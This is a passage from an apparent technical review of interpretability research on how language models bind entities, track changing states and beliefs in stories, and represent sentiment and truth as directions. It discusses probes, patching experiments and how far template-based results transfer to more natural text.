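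The positional account does so badly partly because this version of it treats position as exact. A version that uses a bell curve over positions, without either of the other mechanisms, scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where the answer stood in the clause. Allowing imprecise positions therefore closes more than half of the gap between 0.44 and 0.95. The other mechanisms are still needed to close the rest. When the answer came first in its clause, dropping the reflexive term reduced the score to 0.69, while dropping the lexical term left it at 0.94.

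The 0.95 score is for the model's average predictions for each combination, which are smoother than its predictions on single prompts. The formula also scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on a sports task and in a Qwen model, but the researchers refitted it each time. These results support a common form for the mixture, with weights that may differ between tasks.

### Adding filler and changing the wording

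Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote 1,000 filler sentences, such as "this is a known fact" and "this logic is easy to follow", and placed up to 500 tokens of filler between consecutive groups. The model was again the smallest Gemma, and its task was to say which box an object is in.

The mixture of mechanisms changed little at first, even when the filler made the prompt ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional mechanism and the near misses around it accounted for slightly more of the answers. But the positional information became more blurred. At about 10,000 tokens, it had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, but remained stronger in the second half. The researchers suggest that this combination may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of a long text.

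*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports a related probing result, using prompts that give each of two entities one colour in reality and another in a painting. At an entity's token, the probe could read that entity's colours only slightly better than the other entity's, and this advantage fell to about zero within about 16 filler sentences. The paper concludes that the model goes back to the source of a binding when using it, instead of keeping the binding in a permanent slot. If so, a longer passage makes the source harder to find, which fits the blurring in the Gemma experiment.

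In a separate test on two of the tasks, the researchers wrote 12 ways to phrase a clause and chose one at random for each group, so that one object "is stored in" a box and another "ended up in" one. The results in the smallest Gemma and in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were the same as before, so the mixture of mechanisms does not depend on every clause repeating the same words.

The filler prompts remain far from natural text, although the paper calls the test more naturalistic. The researchers wrote the filler to contain no entities for the model to track, and their padding experiment indicates that the number of entities matters more than length. A real passage of 10,000 tokens would also add people and objects, so it would probably be harder for the positional mechanism to handle than the filler was.

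The clauses that carry the bindings also remain templated. Each states one complete fact about entities that appear nowhere else before the question. In a novel, Ann might appear in fifty sentences, sometimes as "she" or "her sister", so no single clause number would identify her. The lexical mechanism would have a similar problem, because searching for "Ann" would return many clauses. Adding filler or changing the wording doesn't test how a model chooses among them.

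### Models that treat position differently

All nine of these models use RoPE in every layer. Many newer models vary the treatment of position from layer to layer, and some omit it entirely in the layers that attend to the whole text. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, applied the same three-way patch to 22 models, 13 with RoPE throughout and nine of these hybrids. They used 29 versions of the earlier ten tasks, again with 20 groups, and calculated from the pooled results

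positional ratio = positional answers / (lexical answers + reflexive answers).

The ratio was at least 0.59 in every RoPE model and at most 0.53 in every hybrid. That gap is small, but the extremes are far apart. Of the answers that fitted one of the three mechanisms, 65% were positional in the largest Qwen2.5 model and 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model. The positional mechanism had the largest share in every RoPE model and in none of the hybrids. Gemma 2 is a RoPE model and Gemma 3 and 4 are hybrids, so a description of how one generation binds entities can be wrong for the next, even on the same prompts.

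These models differ in many ways besides how they treat position, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three models of 665 million parameters with the same training settings. On the box task, the ratio was 0.30 with RoPE throughout and 0.14 when the layers that attend to the whole text had no position information. A third model kept RoPE everywhere but limited half its layers to a short window of text, and its ratio was 0.40. The drop therefore came from removing the position information, not from the short window. Probes for a group's place in the list were 95% accurate in the first model and 83% in the second, while probes for the object paired with each box were about 99% accurate in both.

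Even the model with RoPE throughout relied mainly on the lexical mechanism here, and the researchers attribute this to the box task. The mix of mechanisms therefore depends on the task as well as the architecture, and natural text contains many tasks at once.

The difference also appears in the models' retrieval accuracy. Enouen and Galhotra hid four entries, each labelled with four words, in 16,000-token texts and asked for one of them. When the labels shared two words, the model with RoPE throughout was right 85% of the time and the hybrid 57%. When asked to return several values stored under one label, the hybrid scored 81% and the RoPE model 35%. If this holds outside such tests, hybrids should have more trouble with documents full of similar names.

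### How many bindings a model can recall

The number of entities also limits which models can be compared. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models lists of entities and their assigned tasks, then a block of distracting tokens, and asked for one of the assignments. They recorded the list length at which recall fell below the midpoint between chance and the model's score on a single assignment.

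The Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters reached this point with only three to six assignments, although the largest is 29 times the size of the smallest. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 24, the most the test allowed. The study measured behaviour and does not establish a mechanism behind it.

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in all the larger Pythia models on prompts with three pairs, which is close to the most these models could recall in the later test. The two tests use different prompts, so the limits may not match exactly. But Pythia would probably get few answers right on prompts with 20 groups, so an experiment there would have little correct recall to explain.

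### Binding in descriptions and documents

Two studies from 2026 used prompts closer to ordinary prose. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) had a language model write four-sentence descriptions of fictional characters, each implying a trait, such as patience, without stating it. They gave Qwen3-32B eight descriptions at a time and trained probes on its activations at the end of each sentence.

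The probes could decode the trait of the character being described almost perfectly, and the previous character's trait with high accuracy. The two traits lay in largely separate directions, which Bogdan and Lindsey call the current-entity and prior-entity slots. Earlier characters' traits were harder to decode, except for the first character's. This exception is similar to the advantage of the first group in a list.

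The model used the prior-entity slot to identify who came after a given character, but to answer a question such as who is tall, it relied on the current-entity slot at that character's own description. A probe that succeeds on prose can therefore find a binding that the model does not use to answer a particular question.

This limitation fits models' difficulty with sentences that put two bindings in one place, such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food." When a second sentence reverses the roles for drinks, most of the models that Bogdan and Lindsey tested had trouble saying what Bob prepares. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly, so newer models may bind entities in a way these experiments have not described.

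The other study, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026), used passages with several facts about each entity, such as where people come from and where they now live. The passages were generated, then rewritten by GPT-4o-mini as more natural narratives. In two models of 8 billion parameters, the activations at each city contained two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation. This extends the idea of a numbered pair to a grid, in which someone's current home might be in cell (2, 2), for the second person and the second relation. Altering activations along the directions encoding these numbers changed or disrupted the models' answers, while altering them along random directions had little or no effect.

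Directions fitted to passages on one subject predicted the grid cells in passages on other subjects with varying success. The predictions improved when the researchers first shifted the new activations by the average difference between matching cells. Calculating that shift requires knowing the correct cells in the new passages, so the improvement is weaker evidence of transfer than accurate predictions without the shift would be.

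Dai and colleagues also avoided direct questions such as where Jose is now living, because the model might answer by matching the question's words to the passage, as an induction head does. They instead gave another person's city as an example and asked for Jose's in the same way, so the model had to infer the relation. Natural text often repeats enough words for matching to work, so a model that can use the grid may not need it there.

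The researchers looked for the grid in a dataset of real documents annotated with the relations between entities. They could detect it when a document's context resembled the passages used to fit the directions. This was an analysis of representations. The researchers say they have not investigated how far the scheme holds in naturally occurring human text.

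## World states in stories: facts, changes and beliefs

Following a story takes more than matching people with foods. A writer may spread the facts about one person over a paragraph, some of those facts later change, and some characters don't learn of the change. Researchers have looked inside language models for representations of these facts, changes and beliefs. They worked out most of their explanations on templates, so it is unclear whether the representations look the same in a story.

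### Decoding facts from a story

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, tried to decode everything that a short passage states about two people. Each passage gives six facts, namely each person's country, favourite food and occupation. The simplest passages state these facts one by one from a template, as in "Greg lives in Peru. Laura lives in Italy." The researchers then had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite each passage as a one-paragraph story and translate the story into Spanish. They computed the probes' directions from templates only, using a 13-billion-parameter model from the Llama 2 family.

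The method first applies four probes, for names, countries, foods and occupations, to the activation at every token in the model's middle layer. Each probe has one direction for every word on its list, computed by averaging the activations for that word and subtracting the average over all the words. The probe returns the word whose direction best fits the activation, or nothing if the fit is below a threshold. This gives a list such as Greg, Laura, Peru and Italy, but does not connect the people to the countries.

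To connect them, the method uses binding IDs, the abstract labels that mark which words belong together. Feng and colleagues looked for the directions that carry these labels, which they call the binding subspace:

1. They took pairs of sentences like the ones about Greg and Laura and moved the two binding IDs to their midpoint. This erased the information about who lived where.
2. They added a vector x to the activations at the names and a vector y to those at the countries, and measured the probability of the right country. The right combination of x and y restores the pairing.
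3. They computed the matrix of second derivatives of this probability (the Hessian), which describes how the effect of x depends on y. A singular value decomposition then picked out the strongest directions, and they kept 50 of 5,120.

The binding similarity of two tokens s and t is

d(s, t) = zₛᵀ U S² Uᵀ zₜ,

where zₛ and zₜ are the tokens' activations at layer 15, the columns of U are the 50 directions, and S weights each direction by its strength. The method attaches every country, food and occupation to the name with which it has the highest similarity. If "Peru" is more similar to "Greg" than to "Laura", the output includes LivesIn(Greg, Peru).

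Feng and colleagues compared the decoded facts with the true ones and with the model's answers to questions about each fact. The Jaccard index here measures the overlap between the reported and true sets of facts.

| Prompts | Probes: all six facts right | Probes: Jaccard index | Asking the model: all six facts right | Asking the model: Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
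| Story | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish story | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |

The two measures differ so much because a single missing fact is enough to fail the stricter test but still leaves a Jaccard index of 5/6, or 0.83. An index of 0.90 on stories requires the binding subspace to work there. Replacing it with a random subspace of the same size lowered the index to 0.32, about what one would get by finding all the right words and assigning each to one of the two people at random.

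The word probes seem to cause more of the loss on stories than the binding does. They found exactly the right names in 99% of stories, the right countries in 92%, the right occupations in 88% and the right foods in 85%. If these errors were independent, all four probes would be right in about 68% of stories, so perfect binding could raise the 55% only to about 68%. If the errors tended to occur in the same stories, that limit would be higher and binding would cause more of the loss. In Spanish, the food probe was right only 58% of the time.

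This test is easier than reading a real story because every country in these passages is somebody's home. The method does not decode the relation between a person and a country, so the probe outputs LivesIn whenever it detects a country. If a story said that Carol left Peru for Italy, the method could output that she lives in both. The test may also be easier because the stories may have been used to set the probes' thresholds. One appendix describes a validation set made from the template, but another mentions validation subsets of the stories and translations.

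The causal evidence comes from templates with three people. Feng and colleagues swapped the part of two names' activations that lies in the binding subspace, and the model then assigned each person the other's country. This worked even for the third person, although the researchers had found the subspace using sentences about only two people. But the similarity score did not clearly separate the second person from the third, and the researchers warn that the method may be too noisy for more than two people.

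Feng and colleagues decoded facts from the stories and translations but ran no other tests on them. The decoding shows that the facts are present in the activations in roughly the form they take on templates, but nothing shows that the model uses that form to answer questions about a story. With the instruction "Always answer the opposite." before a story, the model got all six facts right only 4% of the time, while the probes did so 55% of the time. Feng and colleagues see this as a reason to use such probes for monitoring, but it also means that accurate decoding does not reveal what the model will say.

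### Changes: the box task

The facts in those passages never change. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied prompts in which they do. In the box task, a first sentence lists the contents of seven boxes, and later sentences put objects in, remove them or move them between boxes. One prompt goes like this (Boxes 3 to 6 hold one object each and stay the same):

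| Sentence | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening list | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1 | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

The prompt ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model should list the peach, the watch and the apple.

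Tang and colleagues tested whether CodeLlama-13B updates the table line by line, as a person might. They trained 100 probes on its activations at the final "the", each to predict which box, if any, held a particular object in the dataset. On objects that the prompt mentioned, accuracy stayed below 0.3, against about 0.12 for guessing. Probes that only predicted whether an object was in the queried box reached nearly 0.9, against 0.5 for guessing. Other probes could detect whether the prompt had mentioned an object. So these activations indicate which objects the prompt mentioned and which of them are in the queried box, but reveal little about where the others are.

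The researchers conclude that the model gathers the relevant pieces in parallel, and only after the question identifies a box. They did not find earlier layers representing earlier contents of Box 1, as would be expected if the model applied the changes one at a time after reading the question. They also could not decode the updated contents of a box from the sentence that changed them.

For Put, the model gathers them much as it does for the opening list. The circuits for Put and the opening list share many of the later heads, which fetch the object, but very few of the early ones, which connect it to a box. Yet when the researchers patched heads from one circuit into the other, the early group was the most alike in function. In this model, then, different heads play the same role in two kinds of sentence within a single template.

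### A tag that removes an object everywhere

Unexpectedly, adding a Remove sentence to the prompt raised the logits of most objects, but it raised the removed object's logit much less, so that object dropped in the ranking. This happened even when the sentence was about a box other than the queried one.

Tang and colleagues looked for a tag that marks an object as removed. Probes could read one at both the object ("jar") and the box number ("2"), and more accurately at the number. The researchers then erased the tag by deleting the directions the probes used. Erasing it at "jar" made the model list the jar again, but erasing it at "2" did not. The model therefore uses the tag on the object. That tag doesn't specify a box, so it makes the jar a less likely answer for every box.

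This shortcut never causes an error on the original dataset, because no two boxes contain the same kind of object. The researchers wrote three kinds of prompt on which it should fail, with 300 examples of each, and counted how often CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B wrongly left the object out. When a model made this error, they erased the tag at the object in the Remove sentence and reported the result for the best single layer.

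| Prompt | Failures, 13B | Failures, 70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from Box 0, when the hat is in Box 3; ask about Box 3 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill; remove the one in Box 0; ask about Box 3 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0; ask about Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The repair worked least well in the smaller model when the object came back. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model must also get the order of the two operations right, and erasing a tag can't help with that. The 50% for the larger model is weak evidence, since only about three of its 300 prompts failed.

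Ordinary text often describes the situations that cause these errors. People take one glass from a cupboard and leave five, or throw a letter away and then retrieve it from the bin. If models use the same tag in such text, they should lose track of the remaining glasses. This prediction is untested on natural text, because the new prompts are also templates. A story may also distinguish two glasses by colour or owner. The larger model made fewer mistakes on all three kinds of prompt.

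### An earlier, more hopeful result

Five years earlier, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) had concluded that language models do keep an up-to-date record of a situation. The paper studied BART and T5, two models from 2019, after further training on text from either Alchemy or TextWorld. Each Alchemy text opens with a fixed-form statement of what each beaker holds, followed by instructions that people wrote for pouring, mixing and draining the coloured liquids. TextWorld is a program that generates text-based games.

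Li and colleagues trained linear probes to read the final contents of each beaker from the words that first described it. With T5, the probe got 75.5% of beakers right, compared with 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed. It recovered the complete state of all the beakers in 14.3% of cases, and the complete state in TextWorld in 53.8%. According to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026), Kim and Schuster, who designed the box task, later found that most of the reported accuracy came from trivial cases.

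Li and colleagues also did a causal test. They wrote one text in which the first beaker is emptied and another in which the second is emptied. In the first text, they replaced the activations at the description of the second beaker with those from the second text. No text produced this combination, but if the activations record the beakers' contents, the model should treat both as empty. After the swap, 75.4% of the instructions that T5 generated made sense with both beakers empty, up from 37.9%. The researchers used synthetic text here so that they could score the instructions automatically. As with the propositional probes, the intervention was done on more artificial text than the decoding was.

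Li and colleagues and Tang and colleagues disagree less than they appear to, because they studied different kinds of models and looked for the state in different places. BART and T5 process their input with an encoder, in which every token can attend to later ones, so the vectors at a beaker's description can reflect what happens to the beaker afterwards. Tang and colleagues studied models without such an encoder, so the vector at "Box 1" in the opening list can't reflect the watch, which appears later. Li and colleagues also read each beaker's contents at its own description, while the most direct test on the box task involved looking for the whole state in one vector. A finding about how BART records changes therefore may not hold for current chat models, whatever the kind of text.

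### Beliefs and the lookback mechanism

A story can also require the model to track what each character believes separately from what is true. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses templated stories. In one example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. Neither sees what the other does, so if asked what Bob believes the cup holds, the model should answer "unknown". Instructions at the start of the prompt explain these rules.

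Their explanation rests on a pattern they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. It stores one copy, the address, at an earlier token alongside the payload, which is information it may need later. It moves the other copy, the pointer, to a later token. There, an attention head matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload forward. This suits a model that processes a story before the question, because it can store addresses without knowing which ones it will need.

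To answer "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?", Llama-3-70B uses two lookbacks:

1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are all first.
2. At "beer", it stores the marks of Bob and the bottle as an address, next to the mark of the beer itself.
3. The question supplies pointers to the first character and the first container. They match the address at "beer", and the model retrieves the mark "first drink".
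4. This mark now serves as a pointer to "beer", and the model retrieves the word.

A patching experiment on 80 pairs of stories separated the last two steps. In one story, the right answer was the second drink, coffee. In another, with different drinks, it was the first, tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the vector at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story. The model should then answer "tea" if the vector contained the word, and "beer", the first drink in the coffee story, if it contained only the drink's place in the order. "Beer" was not the right answer in either story. Patching between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", and patching after layer 56 produced "tea".

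A third lookback operates when the text adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, which changes the right answer about the cup from "unknown" to "coffee". The researchers patched in activations from a version of the story in which Bob can see Carla. Patching the sentence about who sees whom worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question worked after layer 31. Between those layers, patching had an effect only when they patched both, as one would expect if an address in one place has to match a pointer in the other. The researchers speculate that this lookback retrieves Carla's mark as the second character.

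They found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B and in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Adding a third character made the task much harder. All three models could still handle stories that had no sentence about who sees whom, and the Qwen model used the same two lookbacks on those stories. None of the models could consistently handle stories that included such a sentence.

### Belief stories from another dataset

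Prakash and colleagues then repeated some of their tests on BigToM, an existing set of belief stories with more varied plots. They could not repeat all of them because changing one detail in a BigToM story can make the rest incoherent. If an open gate causes a flood, for instance, closing the gate leaves the flood without a cause. They ran these tests only on Llama-3-70B and call the results preliminary.

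Those tests gave similar results. In one, the original story concerned oat milk and almond milk, and the right answer was almond milk, the second of the two. The researchers patched in the last token's vector from an unrelated story whose answer, "thrilling plot", came first. When they patched between layers 33 and 51, the model answered "oat milk", which is hard to explain unless the vector contained the answer's position. When they patched after layer 59, the model answered "thrilling plot". The corresponding layers for the template were 34 to 52 and after 56. The visibility test showed the same pattern at slightly earlier layers.

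In both the templated stories and BigToM, the vector at the last token contained the position of the right answer, but the subspace that carried it differed considerably. The model seems to use much the same algorithm on both, but a monitor that reads beliefs along the directions found on the template would probably fail on BigToM.

The representations may differ less than the subspaces do. The researchers find a subspace by training a mask that keeps as few directions as possible while still producing the expected answer. Where several directions carry the same information, two training runs could keep different ones, just as circuit-finding methods return different edges on different runs. Applying the template's subspace to BigToM and measuring the effect would settle this, but the researchers report no such test.

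### What "naturalistic" means in these studies

Prakash and colleagues describe BigToM as a real-world benchmark. Tang and colleagues call the box task naturalistic because earlier studies of changing states had trained tiny models on artificial languages. Drożdż and Heilbron say the box task is closer to a puzzle than to natural language and call their own stories naturalistic, so the term seems to mean "more natural than earlier work".

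The stories by Drożdż and Heilbron follow characters who carry objects from place to place, and the question is where an object ends up. They read more like prose than the box prompts do, but a program generates them from templates, using six names, twelve objects and four locations. About 30% of the sentences include small variations such as an added adjective.

The study compared language models with 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each story. On open questions, the people's accuracy fell from 87% for one object in one place to 65% for three objects moving among three places. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters, stayed near 100%. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters matched the human level in a test that compared the probabilities it gave to a right and a wrong continuation. Earlier work with the box task had found robust tracking only in models with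 billions of parameters and extensive training on code.

More natural wording might explain the difference, but the new test's questions are also about where an object is instead of what a box contains, and the small models don't have to write out an answer. The test doesn't include any analysis of the models' activations, and accuracy alone wouldn't reveal a shortcut like the removal tag, which gives correct answers as long as the stories never include two of the same object.

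### How far each result reaches

| Study | Prompts closest to natural text | Evidence on those prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Stories that a language model wrote from templated facts | Decoding |
| Li and colleagues | Instructions that people wrote for a dataset | Decoding |
| Tang and colleagues | Templates, including some designed to cause errors | Decoding, causal tests and accuracy |
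| Prakash and colleagues | BigToM stories | Causal tests of some steps |
| Drożdż and Heilbron | Templated stories | Accuracy |

None of these prompts is natural text, so any conclusion about novels or news reports is an extrapolation. The belief experiments give the best support for expecting the same procedure in new stories, because Prakash and colleagues intervened on the BigToM stories themselves. Those experiments give little reason, though, to expect to find the record in a new text without fitting new directions. The propositional probes' directions worked on stories they had not been fitted to, but the researchers didn't test whether the model relies on those directions in those stories.

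The stories that Feng and colleagues used may be closer to their template than BigToM is to the belief template. They contain the same facts as the template, with names and foods from the same lists, whereas a BigToM story can be about milk, a flood or a book. If so, the directions might stop working on passages about other subjects, even if the wording were no harder.

The missing causal test on stories could use existing material. One could take a story about Greg and Laura, exchange the binding part of their activations and ask the model where Greg lives. The exchange would have to cover every mention of each person, including "he" and "she". This may be possible, because Feng and colleagues found that in template sentences that refer back to two people as "the former" and "the latter", each phrase had the same binding information as the name it stood for.

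## Sentiment and truth directions: from template sentences to reviews and reworded statements

A model needs several representations that work together to track what several characters believe. Sentiment and truth look simpler. A film review is favourable or unfavourable and a statement is true or false, so a model might represent each property as a single direction in its activation space.

### Directions as differences of means

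An activation is a list of numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Real models use hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the activations at two positive words are (4, 5) and (6, 3), and those at two negative words are (0, 2) and (2, 0). The positive words average (5, 4) and the negative words (1, 1). The difference of means is

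(5, 4) − (1, 1) = (4, 3).

This arrow has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives a direction of length 1, (0.8, 0.6). An activation's score along this direction is 0.8 times its first number plus 0.6 times its second. The positive words score 6.2 and 6.6 and the negative words 1.2 and 1.6, so a threshold of 3.9, halfway between the two groups' averages, separates them. The propositional probes for countries and foods used a similar subtraction, with one direction for each word.

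A direction also allows narrow causal tests. Directional ablation removes an activation's score along the direction, and directional patching replaces it with the score from another prompt. Both leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

### From a film-review template to real reviews

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction using the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", followed by a prompt for a conclusion about the film. A program fills both slots with positive words or both with negative ones. The researchers used five methods to compute a direction from the activations at the adjectives, including difference of means and distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the model's answer as much as possible. In the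 first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions were similar, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 (1 means the same direction, and random directions scored near 0).

They then used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews that people labelled as positive or negative. They added "Review Sentiment:" to the end of each review and had Pythia-2.8b predict the next word. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%.

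Removing the DAS directions at every token and layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62% and reduced the logit difference by 71%. Removing random directions changed both by less than 1%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%.

This is a causal test on natural text. The researchers removed directions found with a template and measured how the model's answers changed on sentences that critics wrote for people choosing a film. The random control is important because accuracy that starts at 100% can only fall. But the reviews share a topic with the template, and the added ending turns every review into a classification prompt, so the test doesn't show how much the direction matters when a model continues a review.

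A patching experiment measured how much of the effect was lost between the template sentences and the reviews. The researchers took 460 pairs of review phrases that Pythia-1.4b classified correctly and, in a single layer, replaced one phrase's sentiment score with the other's. They reported the best layer for each method.

| How they found the direction | Answers reversed, template | Answers reversed, reviews | Change in logit difference, template | Change in logit difference, reviews |
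|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 54% | 110% | 47% |
| Logistic regression | 86% | 17% | 71% | 31% |
| Difference of means | 82% | 17% | 74% | 28% |
| Random direction | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

All the methods transferred to some extent, but the difference of means reversed only about a fifth as many answers on the reviews as on the template. DAS worked much better than the simpler methods on these phrases, although Tigges and colleagues warn that it can overfit to its training data.

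### Sentiment stored at punctuation

Models seem to store the sentiment of earlier words at commas and full stops, which have no sentiment of their own. Tigges and colleagues found this on a second template, in which John loves parties, Mark hates them (or the reverse), and the model has to predict how one of them feels about an invitation. They froze the attention patterns in Pythia-2.8b so that its heads could not respond to a patch by attending elsewhere. Patching only the words before the commas reduced the logit difference by 38%, and patching only the commas reduced it by 37%.

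Punctuation became more important when the researchers inserted irrelevant text about hats after each preference. Patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them when there was no filler, and 1.15 times the effect with 22 tokens of filler. If this trend continues over longer distances, punctuation may matter more in an article than in a template.

On the real reviews, removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the 38 points lost when it was removed everywhere. Measured by logit difference, the share was about a quarter (an 18% drop compared with 71%). Replacing the whole activation at each comma with an average had almost the same effect as removing only the sentiment direction, so this direction seems to account for most of what the commas contribute to the answer.

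On the film template, GPT-2 small stored a summary of the sentiment at the last occurrence of the word "movie". A summary also appeared partway through the text in reviews, but the token that holds it varies with the text and perhaps with the model.

### Sentiment on web text

Tigges and colleagues also scored tokens from OpenWebText along the sentiment directions in GPT-2 small's first layer, and had GPT-4 label a sample as positive, neutral or negative. Positive words dominated one end of the scale, negative words the other, and neutral words the middle. Among the most extreme 0.1% of tokens at each end, the direction found by difference of means gave the right sign 80% of the time, and the one found by logistic regression did so 89% of the time.

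This is weaker evidence than the ablation because it involves no intervention, and the researchers made only a cursory check of GPT-4's labels. First-layer activations also mainly reflect the word itself, so a direction that separated positive words from negative ones, regardless of what the writer meant, would do well.

In a small test on 27 phrases with negations, later layers took some account of context. In "Don't doubt it", for example, the score at "doubt" started out negative and became positive in later layers. Between the first layer and the tenth, the scores changed sign in 78% to 100% of the phrases, depending on the method.

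The researchers suspected that their sentiment direction might split into more specific ones. Because a shared direction may not capture sentiment fully, *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) holds an event fixed and varies both its sentiment and how the sentiment is used. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes representations of particular emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

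### Truth on short statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a truth direction in three LLaMA-2 models. They used templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", along with statements that translated Spanish words or compared numbers. They kept the statements simple so that the models could almost certainly distinguish true ones from false ones. Patching suggested that the models store whether a statement is true in the activations at its end, including those at its full stop.

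The probes transferred between topics. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. Transfer was worse in the 7-billion-parameter model.

Such a probe might detect probable text instead of true text. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on unrelated passages that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95), but did worse than chance on statements where the two conflict. For example, "France" is the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", but it makes the statement false.

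They also intervened. A prompt gave two labelled statements about Spanish words and then a third for the model to label TRUE or FALSE. The researchers added the truth direction to the activations at the end of a false statement and computed

effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false),

where D is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. An effect of 1 means that the model called the false statements true as confidently as it did real true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means from city statements and their negations had an effect of 0.85, and 0.97 in the opposite experiment, which made true statements seem false. The logistic regression direction from the same data managed only 0.33 and 0.52, although both probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

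The control, a difference of means from likely and unlikely text, was less reassuring here. Its effects in the same model were 0.70 and 0.54, which surprised the researchers. They suggest this may be because truth and probability are closely linked in the Spanish statements. Repeating the intervention on negated translations, where the correlation between them is −0.89, would better separate truth from probability.

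Marks and Tegmark tested classification on more varied statements from earlier datasets, but they ran these interventions only on the Spanish template. Their work therefore includes no intervention on truth comparable to the sentiment ablation on reviews.

### Why negation breaks some probes

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two earlier kinds of truth probe on LLaMA 30b. One was a small neural network trained on labelled statements about topics such as animals and companies. It did well on topics left out of its training but failed on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". According to their summary, *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*, five of six probes scored below chance. Results were still poor after they added the original statements and some negated ones on another topic to the training data. In their later paper,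 *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they report that accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

The other kind of probe needs no labels. It looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite values. The probes met this goal almost perfectly but were only 50% to 57% accurate, so they had found a property that reverses under negation but is not truth.

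A score below chance suggests that a probe has learned something that negation reverses. Suppose the first number in a two-dimensional model represents truth and the second represents how closely the city and country are associated.

| Statement | Truth | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 3) |
| Paris is in Australia | false | (−1, −3) |
| Paris is not in Australia | true | (1, −3) |
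| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 3) |

The two statements without "not" give a difference of (2, 6), which depends mostly on association. A probe using this direction scores "Paris is not in Australia" at 2 × 1 + 6 × (−3) = −16 and "Paris is not in France" at 16, so it gets both wrong. Averaging over all four statements instead gives means of (1, 0) for the true statements and (−1, 0) for the false ones. Their difference is (2, 0), which doesn't depend on association.

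Marks and Tegmark address the negation problem by training probes on statements together with their opposites. This made the probes generalise better, but it did not always help the interventions. In the 13-billion-parameter model, when "smaller than" statements were added to "larger than" ones, the effect of interventions meant to make false statements seem true fell from 0.71 to 0.26.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer a related defence. They use two directions, one that tracks truth whether or not the statement contains "not" and one that reverses when the statement is negated. Their classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

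Later work suggests that the relation between these directions depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes in every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on city statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, their AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones, but in the middle layers they ranked them well. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two directions explained about equal shares of the variation related to truth. In later layers, the general truth direction explained the larger share.

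This supports the claim that models compute something more general than association. It does not explain Levinstein and Herrmann's failures, because they used late layers, read the last word of a statement instead of the full stop, and used statements that Marks and Tegmark call confusing. No study has tested which of these differences matters.

### Statements with typos, odd word order or another language

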